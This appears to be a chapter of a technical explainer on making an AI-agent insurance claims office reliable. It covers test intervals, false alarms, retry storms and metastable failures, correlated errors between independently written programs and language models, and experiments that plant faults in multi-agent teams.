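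Regular tests limit how long an idle standby can be dead without anyone noticing. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 days on average and the office tests it every 30 days. A failure can come at any point between two tests, so on average the standby stays dead for half the interval. It is therefore dead for (1/1,000) × 30/2, or 1.5%, of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to 0.35%. If nobody tests it, it has a 31% chance of being dead after a year.

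Daily testing can make a standby less available, because it may be unavailable during each test. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) calculated the best interval in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the US nuclear regulator. If λ is the failure rate, T is the time between tests and τ is the length of a test, the standby is unavailable for about λT/2 + τ/T of the time. This is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For the office's standby and a one-hour test, the best interval is about nine days, which leaves it unavailable 0.9% of the time. Daily tests would raise that to 4.2%. The interval need not be exact. In one of the report's examples, the best interval is 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the unavailability within 10% of its minimum.

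The formula assumes that the test finds every defect and causes none. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term for defects that the test does not check for, and no testing schedule can reduce this term. If the office's test only checks that the old claims program starts and runs, the program will pass every time, even with last year's policy terms. The test may also cause a defect if the tester forgets to reconnect the standby afterwards. McWilliams and Martz, in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, include four types of human error in their calculation of the best interval.

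### How many alarms are real

Suppose 400 of the day's 10,000 claims are wrong, and the office adds a check that catches 90% of wrong claims but also flags 5% of good ones. It catches 360 wrong claims and misses 40. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 good claims. Only 43% of its 840 alarms are real, because there are 24 times as many good claims as wrong ones.

| Wrong claims in 10,000 | Wrong claims caught | Good claims flagged | Alarms | Real alarms |
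|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90% | 5% | 840 | 43% |
| 400 | 100% | 5% | 880 | 45% |
| 400 | 90% | 1% | 456 | 79% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 543 | 8% |

Catching every wrong claim hardly raises the share of alarms that are real, but flagging fewer good claims raises it a lot. In the last row, a well-run office has reduced its errors to 50 a day, the most its managers allow, but eleven out of twelve alarms are false. People who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

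The office could require two different checks to flag a claim before raising an alarm. If both have the original error rates and err independently, they produce 324 real alarms and 24 false ones, so 93% of alarms are real. They also miss 76 wrong claims, compared with the 40 that one check misses. If both checks wrongly flag the same unusual but correct invoices, the number of false alarms falls much less.

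### The queue of alarms

Someone has to look at each alarm. The ten reviewers already have 500 flagged claims a day, so suppose the office employs another ten people for the alarms. Each alarm identifies the doubtful figure and takes five minutes to check, so the new team can clear 120 an hour. The 840 alarms arrive at 105 an hour over an eight-hour day, so the team can keep up.

Then a shared fault doubles the arrivals to 210 an hour for two hours. The backlog grows by 90 an hour and reaches 180. The last alarm to join it waits an hour and a half, and by then its payment may already have gone out. When arrivals return to normal, the team can spare only 15 checks an hour for the backlog, so clearing it takes 12 hours, or a day and a half of work.

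Two more people would raise the team's capacity by a fifth, to 144 checks an hour. The backlog would then reach only 132, and with 39 checks an hour to spare, the team would clear it in under three and a half hours. Recovery time depends on the capacity left over after normal work, which a small increase in staff can more than double. Real alarms arrive unevenly, so a team with this little spare capacity would sometimes have a queue even on an ordinary day.

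Grouping alarms may help more than hiring. If the 210 extra alarms all concern invoices from one chain of garages, a program that groups alarms by garage can present them as one problem. One person can then stop payments to that chain while the others handle unrelated alarms.

### What a signal can trigger

A *retry* is the response that takes the least effort. If the policy database does not respond, the extraction agent resends its query after one second, then after two, four and eight. The growing delays give the database time to recover, and a small random addition to each delay keeps hundreds of agents from retrying at the same moment. Retries suit brief faults, such as a lost message, but they also mask those faults. In a textbook chapter on fault tolerance, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) include resending lost data among their examples of masking. The office should therefore count retries,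 or it will not notice when the database responds only on the third attempt.

A retry can repeat work that already succeeded. If the payment program pays a claim but its confirmation gets lost, the deciding agent will order the payment again. Each order needs a unique number so that the payment program can discard the duplicate. A retry will also do little to fix a systematic mistake, such as copying the bold figure from an invoice.

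If retries fail, the office can switch to a standby, which engineers call *failover*. Service stops until the timeout expires, the standby starts, and it finds out which claims the first agent had finished. Sometimes the claim itself causes the crash, perhaps because a damaged file makes the agent run out of memory. The standby will then crash on it too, so the office should set aside any claim that has stopped two agents.

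A *circuit breaker* is a small program that sits between a node and its callers and isolates the node when it is failing. It counts failed requests. After five failures in a row, for example, it blocks all requests for a minute, and callers get an immediate refusal instead of waiting for a timeout. It then lets one request through as a trial. If that succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if not, the breaker blocks requests for another minute. It responds only to failures it can detect, so plausible but wrong amounts will not trip it.

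Isolating a faulty component also removes capacity. Huang and colleagues describe an incident in which an Azure storage server was almost full, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The program kept sending it data, and the server repeatedly crashed and restarted. Eventually a failure detector classified the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. This reduced total storage and put more pressure on the other servers, leading to a cascade of similar failures.

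When a failure has corrupted records, the office can do a *rollback*, returning to a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of an earlier state) and repeating the work done since. Choosing how often to save is like choosing how often to test a standby, because each save takes time, but a crash loses half the work done between saves on average. An agent that takes one minute to save its work and crashes every ten hours on average should save about every 35 minutes (√(2 × 1 × 600)).

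Rollback needs a checkpoint from before the error. If the office keeps nightly copies for two weeks and discovers the wrong invoice amounts after twenty working days, every copy contains the error. Restoring the database also does not recover payments that have already gone out, so the office has to take a new action, such as asking the claimant to return the £80.

The last option is *reduced service*, the degraded mode described earlier, in which people handle the urgent claims and the rest wait. The office might also keep paying claims under £200 automatically. It should decide in advance which signals start and end this mode, or the restrictions can last long after the fault is fixed.

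### Retries that keep an overload going

A response meant to fix a failure can prolong it. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the shock has passed. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues gave the pattern this name in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), after years of operating large systems. Brooker (2021) reviewed the paper on his blog and thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such problems.

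The best-known example is the *retry storm*. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client without an answer resends its request every four steps. After a small surge, the server catches up following a short delay, but after a large enough surge, the backlog grows without limit even though new requests are back to 30 per step.

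The tipping point is a queue of roughly 140 requests, which takes the server four steps to clear at 35 requests per step. If the queue is shorter, most clients get their answer before they retry, and the server works off the backlog at five requests per step. If it is longer, clients send every request at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more requests per step and falls further behind. When the wait reaches eight steps, clients send a third copy. The server spends much of its time answering requests it has already answered.

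Limiting each client to one retry does not help, because the server can still receive 60 requests per step, which is too many. Limiting retries across all clients to 10% of requests could work, because the server would then receive at most 33 requests per step and could recover. In the simulation, lengthening the delay after each retry also removes the failure, but clients wait longer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle new requests before retries. New requests alone never exceed its capacity, so it can use the remaining five places per step for the backlog.

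Retries multiply when nodes call one another in a chain. If an agent tries a tool three times, the tool tries a service three times and the service tries a database three times, one request can reach a failing database 27 times.

Such failures are rare but serious. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from hundreds of public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load, for instance by turning requests away. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common. The reports cover only incidents serious enough to publish, often with few details, so they cannot show how often a system came close to such a failure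 and recovered.

Removing the retries would be a poor remedy. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that timeouts, retries and similar mechanisms prevent or soften most failures in cloud services. Designers also can't always avoid the danger by keeping the load low. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. To be safe without the cache, the operator would have to serve only 300 or buy ten times the database capacity. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and sometimes requires a lot of spare capacity.

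Metastable failures can take forms other than overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace them to components that each respond sensibly to a disturbance but disturb one another in doing so. At a large gaming platform, this made the number of active servers swing up and down repeatedly. An alarm triggered only by long queues could miss such swings.

People can take part in the loop too. The claims office receives 10,000 claims a day and can handle 10,526. Suppose an outage has left it so far behind that claimants wait more than two days, and some resubmit their claims. If more than about 5% resubmit, the total exceeds the office's capacity, and the backlog keeps growing even after every agent is working again. The office could break the loop by recognising duplicates before an agent reads them, or by telling claimants on the first day that their claim has arrived and when to expect an answer.

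## Experiments: whether independent programs and AI models fail together

The benefit of voting depends on how often replicas fail on the same input. The calculations so far have relied on an assumed figure, such as 20% of failures having a common cause. An experiment can measure the actual figure, because the experimenter knows the right answer for every input and can count how many replicas got it wrong.

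### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A backup copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, so in *N-version programming* several people or teams write the program separately from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Some systems used this method by the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

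Multi-version programming assumes that people who work apart make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

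The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

Programs from the two universities also failed together, so sharing a classroom does not explain the joint failures either. Some programmers had the same misconception. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs also failed together when the same unusual input triggered seemingly unrelated faults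 in different parts of the code.

Voting would still have helped. Based on the counts, two or more programs in a trio picked at random from the 27 would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million. That rate is 19 times lower than the average single program's, but it would have been about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) how programs can fail together even if their programmers share nothing except the problem. Their theory uses the probability θ that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, as Bishop and van der Meulen describe it in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*. This probability is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones.

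If a separately written program fails on a particular input with probability θ, two such programs both fail on it with probability θ². Over all inputs, they fail together at a rate equal to the average of θ², which is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The usual independence formula leaves out the variance. Suppose 99% of invoices are so easy that no program misreads them, and each program has a 50% chance of misreading each of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of invoices. If their failures were independent across all invoices, two programs would fail together on 25 invoices in a million, but they actually do so on 2,500.

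A variance cannot be negative, so by this theory separately written programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative. For example, a program that reads the invoice fails on smudged invoices, while one that works from the garage's price list fails on unlisted repairs, so the two could fail together less often than independence predicts.

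Supporters of N-version programming disputed the 1986 experiment, among them Algirdas Avižienis, who later co-wrote the dependability taxonomy described above. Knight and Leveson quote the main objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*: 200 tests were too few, the students' development process was casual, and the program was too small to allow much diversity. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs. They had removed 82 faults from these programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

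Knight and Leveson answered that voting depends on coincident failures, which counting identical faults does not measure. They had found no published failure rates for the six programs. They also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that it left less room for diversity than their own specification did. The reply is one side's account of the dispute, but it also reports a separate study, led by NASA, with one of the critics on the team. That study ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs, and the results again contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. Voting helped a good deal here too, since the average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average trio on 0.02%.

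Better testing may not solve the problem. Knight and Leveson cite a comparison of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that test writers may overlook the same cases as the programmers. But all these experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had tested. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in a later study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

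Most software projects long avoided N-version programming because three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Whether those versions fail independently depends partly on the models that write them.

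### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's HELM project (71 models, 14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

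For multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the study counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson instead counted how often programs failed on the same input. Evaluating a voting system requires both figures, because two wrong replicas can outvote a third only if they give the same answer.

When both models in a pair answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Almost every pair agreed more often than it would have at random.

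Using models from different companies reduced agreement on errors only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on HELM. For the résumés, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance. A shared base architecture added about eight points on the Hugging Face questions, the only collection with data on architecture. One of Google's models and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

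More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company. This weakens the case for an office to take a vote among the best models on the market. The models may be becoming more alike. Alternatively, the questions that accurate models still get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong option. The random level does not reflect this, because it is calculated as if all wrong options were equally attractive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for a question's difficulty or how close a wrong answer is to the right one. They also caution that multiple-choice questions and numerical ratings give a limited view of what models can do, and that judging a résumé is subjective.

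Shared errors weaken checking as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Every marking model they tried therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. An office that has a second model check the first would miss errors for the same reason and underestimate the error rate.

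They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent random choices would leave out only 0.3%. (Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom every employer would be right to reject.)

### The vote and the best member

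*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared a majority vote of fifteen models with the best single model. Law students and a legal team wrote 1,042 questions, including 305 multiple-choice questions with four options, and the models answered them without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the vote got 84.3%, a difference of 19 questions. A manager who decides against a vote still has to choose which model to use.

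Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because models fail together. Their figures are stronger evidence that models fail together than that voting does not help. The fifteen models were right about 75% of the time on average, and the majority vote beat that average by almost ten points and outperformed eleven of the fifteen. But if fifteen models of that accuracy had made errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 98% of questions. The shortfall comes from shared errors. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. This figure needs to be compared with chance, though. If it is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone gives 67% when two models fail and 100% when only one does.

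At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% to mean that the group as a whole "knows" the answer, but a result no better than chance is no evidence of hidden knowledge that a better voter could extract.

Some questions were also unfair. A few of the hardest referred to a document the models did not have, or to a recent court ruling that was probably missing from their training data. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions make models fail together for reasons that would not apply in an office that supplies the documents. They account for only part of the shortfall, since the vote got 48 questions wrong and all fifteen models failed on just five.

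Tunctürk and colleagues made the same comparison with their three models that read hazard codes, a task closer to the claims office's work. The models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency on nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. An answer counted as correct only if its whole list of codes matched the official record. Each model read each page ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons, which left 267.

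OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 87 calls. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model small enough for an office to run on its own computers, failed on 30 of 90. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. It failed in one of 90 rounds, the one described earlier in which a lost reply left only two models. GPT-5-mini alone would have done slightly better.

Nine substances are too few to tell whether the vote or the best model fails less often. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate failure probabilities of 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini and 1.2% to 5.0% for the vote, and these ranges overlap. Their calculation treats ten readings of one page as ten separate pieces of evidence. Counting each substance once, and as a failure only if most of its readings failed, widens both ranges to roughly 0.4% to 33%.

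The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the models fail together. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same round, although about three such rounds would be expected if their failures were independent. But all of Gemini's failures came from one of the seven substances with more than one code, and all of Qwen's came from three others. If these substances were chosen at random, there would be a four in seven chance of no overlap. The models may also have recalled the hazard codes instead of reading them, since the codes are public and may have been in their training data. The instructions told the models not to use general chemical knowledge, but nothing could enforce this. On documents the models have never seen, such as new invoices, they might do worse and fail together more often.

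### Running one model again, or choosing others

The cheapest way to get several answers is to run one model several times. Fortuna and Bertalanič proved that a vote among these answers settles on the one the model gives most often. Voting can therefore correct errors that are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose a model reads the correct amount from an invoice 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong amounts, each 10% of the time. With enough runs, the correct amount wins almost every vote, even though most runs are wrong. But if the other 60% of runs all give the same wrong amount, such as a price printed in bold, that amount wins almost every vote.

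The hazard-code experiment resembled the second case. Qwen failed on all ten readings of each of three substances, for 30 failures in total. Gemini failed on most of its readings of one substance. Voting over repeated runs of either model would not have corrected the failures on any of these substances, but voting among different models corrected nearly all the failures. Both models ran on a setting that suppresses random variation, so repeated runs were unlikely to differ.

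Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if models err independently, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model may add more to the group than a more accurate one.

Their mathematical model resembles Eckhardt and Lee's. On each question, every language model has a score with two parts, one shared by all the models, which reflects how hard the question is for all of them, and one of its own. The model errs if its score falls below a threshold. If each language model has error rate e and the scores of any two have correlation ρ, a system that combines them cannot have an error rate below Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ), however many it combines and however well it combines them. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With an error rate of 20% and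 a correlation of 0.55, this limit is about 13%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 19%, so adding models can lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

Turkmen and colleagues tested a model-selection method on twelve models and 4,183 medical exam questions, which they turned into 8,366 true-or-false statements. The method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the selected models already provide. Scores correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 across families. After picking two OpenAI models, the method therefore picked one from each of three other developers.

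These five models together got 16.3% of the statements wrong. A group chosen purely for accuracy, mostly from OpenAI, got 17.0% wrong, about the same as the best model alone. Choosing for diversity therefore saved only seven errors per thousand statements, at five times the cost of a single model. The gain was also modest in a test on film reviews, where the average correlation was 0.90.

Increasing diversity at the expense of accuracy made results worse. A rival method that penalised similarity more heavily added some of the weakest models early on, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers hired the best candidates more often when they used the latest model from each company than when they used models picked at random, even though the latest models shared more errors.

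Adding models can also make the combined answer worse. On 5,000 general-knowledge questions, six well-chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, while all thirteen available models had 17.1%, which was worse than the best single model. Turkmen and colleagues combined the answers by looking up each pattern of true and false answers in past data to find which verdict had usually been right, rather than by counting votes. Part of the reason for the higher error rate is that thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 past statements to learn from. The method therefore suits an office that already has thousands of claims with known answers.

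### When several models beat one

The table compares the error rates in these experiments. For the programs, the combined figure is the average over all possible trios.

| Experiment | Average member | Best member | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, missile programs | 0.07% | 0% | 0.004% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models on law | 25.5% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Tunctürk and colleagues, 3 models on hazard codes | 14% | 0% | 1.1% |
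| Turkmen and colleagues, 5 chosen models on medicine | 22% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| Turkmen and colleagues, 6 chosen models on general knowledge | 19% | 15.0% | 14.1% |

Every combination beat its average member, so an office that cannot tell which model is best has good reason to combine several by voting. The best one can be hard to identify when failures are rare. A program that fails on 700 inputs in a million has an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests, so those tests could not have picked out the six programs that never failed. Errors on Colombian law were common enough that a few hundred questions identified the best model.

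Only the last two combinations beat their best member, and the gains were small. For both, Turkmen and colleagues chose models based on how their errors complemented each other, and most members were nearly as good as the best. By contrast, the weakest of the fifteen models tested on Colombian law made more than four times as many errors as the strongest but had an equal vote.

Whether comparing models reveals an error also depends on the form of the answer. Two models that both misjudge a true-or-false statement give the same wrong answer, so the comparison misses the error. If the answer is an amount of money, models that are wrong may give different figures, and the disagreement reveals the error. They can still agree on a wrong figure if something on the page, such as a price in bold, leads them all to it.

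The office can use 1,000 past claims with known answers to measure how often its own models fail together. If two extraction models each err on 10% of the claims and their errors are independent, both will err on about ten of the same claims. Suppose they instead both err on 40, and give the same wrong amount on 30 of those. A majority vote between these two and a third model will then get at least those 30 claims (3%) wrong, however accurate the third model is. On the other ten, the two models give different wrong amounts, so if the third model is correct, all three disagree and the claim goes to a reviewer.

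## Experiments: faults planted in teams of AI agents

The models in the experiments above answered separately. In a team, agents do different parts of a job and read one another's output, so an agent can repeat a mistake that it would not have made alone. Researchers study this with fault injection. They run a team on tasks with known answers, break one or more agents, run the tasks again and measure how far the score falls.

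The result depends on which agent the experimenters break, how they break it, and which agents read its output. A broken agent may return only error messages, give random answers, or do its job normally but slip in plausible mistakes. In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. For example, an extraction agent sends facts to the deciding agent, which sends an order to the payment program. In a *hub* arrangement, a coordinator hands out work to several workers and combines their results. In an *all-to-all* arrangement, every agent reads what every other agent writes. A team of ten agents has nine links in a chain or hub arrangement and 45 in an all-to-all arrangement.

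### One faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these arrangements in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They planted faults in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent still did its job but made errors the others were unlikely to notice. In the other, a program intercepted an agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents did not know that one of them was faulty.

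The study tested six existing systems, two for each arrangement, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The systems wrote programs, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two answers was better. One faulty agent reduced performance by an average of 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in "flat" systems, where agents talk in both directions, and 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent judges or combines the others' work. The arrangements ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of these drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, which cannot average 5.5%.

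Huang and colleagues explain the hierarchy's advantage by noting that the judging agent always sees several versions of an answer, from agents doing the same subtask. A chain with a single programmer lacks this redundancy, so the advantage can't be credited to hierarchy alone. The flat systems were also a weak test of all-to-all communication, since one had only two agents and the other was a single model playing two to five roles.

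In the hierarchical systems, Huang and colleagues put faults only in the workers, never in the judge. In two of the other systems, they also tested a faulty instruction-giving agent, which lowered the programming score more than a faulty agent that followed instructions. In a simulated software company, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In a two-agent system, it was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant.

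Planted faults lowered scores most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in judging answers and 4.7% in translation. Errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, did more damage than errors of grammar, which language models spot easily. Scores also fell more when the faulty agent made mistakes in more of its messages than when it made more mistakes in each message. In three systems, raising the share of wrong lines from 40% to 60% improved the result, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. Sometimes a team did better with planted errors than without them. In one case, another agent sent code back because of a planted error, and the programming agent fixed an older mistake at the same time.

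A false message can also suppress a failure signal. When a comment beside a faulty line of code claimed that the bug had been corrected, agents accepted code that they had rejected without the comment. This happened in all six systems.

Huang and colleagues then tested two checks: an instruction to every agent to challenge what it received, and an extra agent that inspected and corrected every message. In a three-agent programming chain, an agent with rewritten instructions had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The instruction to challenge raised it to 70.7 on its own, the inspector alone to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. However, the inspector was never faulty in these tests. Because every message passes through it, a faulty inspector could do more harm than a faulty programmer.

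### Agents that answer at random or drop out

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted cruder faults. Its agents discuss a question for several rounds, and in each round every agent has the same probability p of giving a random answer. A team's resilience is the area under the curve of its accuracy, F(p), from p = 0 to p = 1, divided by F(0). A score of 1 would mean that faults make no difference. For example, a team whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% as p rises in steps of 0.2 scores about 0.59. A team that starts at 40% and loses the same proportions also scores 0.59, so the measure does not show which team is more accurate.

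Zhou and colleagues tested 30 teams on a chess task, with the links between agents drawn at random. Teams with more agents and more links were generally more resilient. In a case study with the numbers of agents and links held fixed, a hierarchical team did better than a centralised one, and rewriting the agents' instructions also helped.

Voting theory predicts much of this, because the agents fail independently, their random answers rarely match, and the final answer combines all the agents' answers.

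Agents that depend on one another can also fail because another has stopped. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which no agent waits for another. Each agent works on the whole problem at its own pace, publishes finished pieces to a shared datastore and searches it for pieces that others have published. In one test, teams looked for 20 contradictions planted in a collection of software manuals. Seven working agents found 19.4% of them, and eight found 23.1%. When the eighth agent instead returned an error message at every step, the team found 19.4%, the same as seven working agents alone, so it lost only the broken agent's own contribution.

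Sharing notes alone does not produce this result. In a rival system where agents also write to a shared context, one failing agent brought the score below 1%, although that system never found more than 7% of the contradictions in this test even when all its agents were working properly. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rival system first splits up the task, and a failure at that step can ruin all the later work.

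They also made agents drop out at random. When each of eight agents missed four steps out of five, the team solved 22.0% of a set of theorem-proving problems, about the same as a single agent that was always present (24.0%). With all eight always present, the team solved 49.0%. A system with a central coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed only one step in five.

All these faulty agents were silent or obviously broken. An agent that publishes plausible mistakes would be a harder test, because its messages stay in the datastore after it stops. Searches rank messages higher when other agents have cited them often, so a mistake that several agents had relied on would appear near the top. The contradiction test would not penalise such mistakes much, since wrong reports lose no points.

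The design also gives little signal when an agent fails. Messages do not show their authors, so the working agents cannot tell when another agent has stopped publishing. Someone outside the team would have to count each agent's messages to notice. Every agent depends on the datastore, where Qi and colleagues planted no faults.

### How one error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a single false claim spreads through a team of agents, which a final score does not show. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or if its conclusion would not hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count. The *coverage* of the error is the average probability that an agent has adopted it.

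Their model resembles models of infectious disease. In each round, every agent that has adopted the claim may pass it to each agent that reads its output, with probability β. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ, perhaps because it notices the mistake. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

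where the product runs over the agents j whose output agent i reads. The bracket is the probability that at least one of them passes the claim on, assuming that their attempts are independent.

Suppose five agents all read one another's messages and one of them starts with a false claim. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that fit the all-to-all experiments best, an average of 2.5 agents hold the claim after one round and 3.9 after two.

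The model also gives a threshold: while few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its links reinforce one another. For n agents, ρ is n − 1 in an all-to-all team and √(n − 1) in a hub with two-way links. With ten agents, ρ is 9 in the all-to-all team and 3 in the hub, so by this measure an error starts to spread more easily in the all-to-all team.

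In practice, the threshold did little to distinguish teams in which errors would spread from teams in which they wouldn't. The best-fitting δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error once they had adopted it. Even two agents that read each other's messages (ρ = 1) would be above the threshold at any of the measured values of β. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the criterion never predicts growth, even though an error at the start can reach every later agent.

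Final coverage was 100% in the hub, 98% in the all-to-all team, 92% in the layered team and 82% in a layered team with sideways links. The curves from the formula above typically differed from the measured ones by three to seven percentage points. This is a good fit, but Xie and colleagues chose β and δ for each arrangement to match those same measured curves. It shows that the equation can describe how errors spread, but is much weaker evidence that it could predict the spread in a new team.

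Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, attempted such a prediction with a model called REPA. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. REPA then estimates how changes in earlier messages alter each agent's input and how a change in that input alters the agent's output.

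Multiplying these effects along the workflow gives the change in the final answer. Suppose, with a single kind of error, that the extraction agent passes on 80% of a change in its input and the deciding agent passes on 50%. The final output then changes by 40% of the original disturbance. If an error reaches the end by several routes, the model adds their contributions. (REPA uses matrices in place of single percentages because one kind of error can turn into another.)

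A system's *susceptibility* is the size of the change in its final output relative to the size of the planted change. Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and question sets, with separate questions for fitting and testing. The rank correlation between REPA's predictions and measured susceptibility averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the test conditions. A direct regression reached 0.47.

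REPA therefore gives a useful ranking of weak spots, at least in a workflow it has already been fitted to, but it does not give the probability that a task will fail. A large change in the output may even be an improvement, because the normal run may be wrong. The same language model scores the differences in both fitting and testing, so any error it cannot recognise is missing from both.

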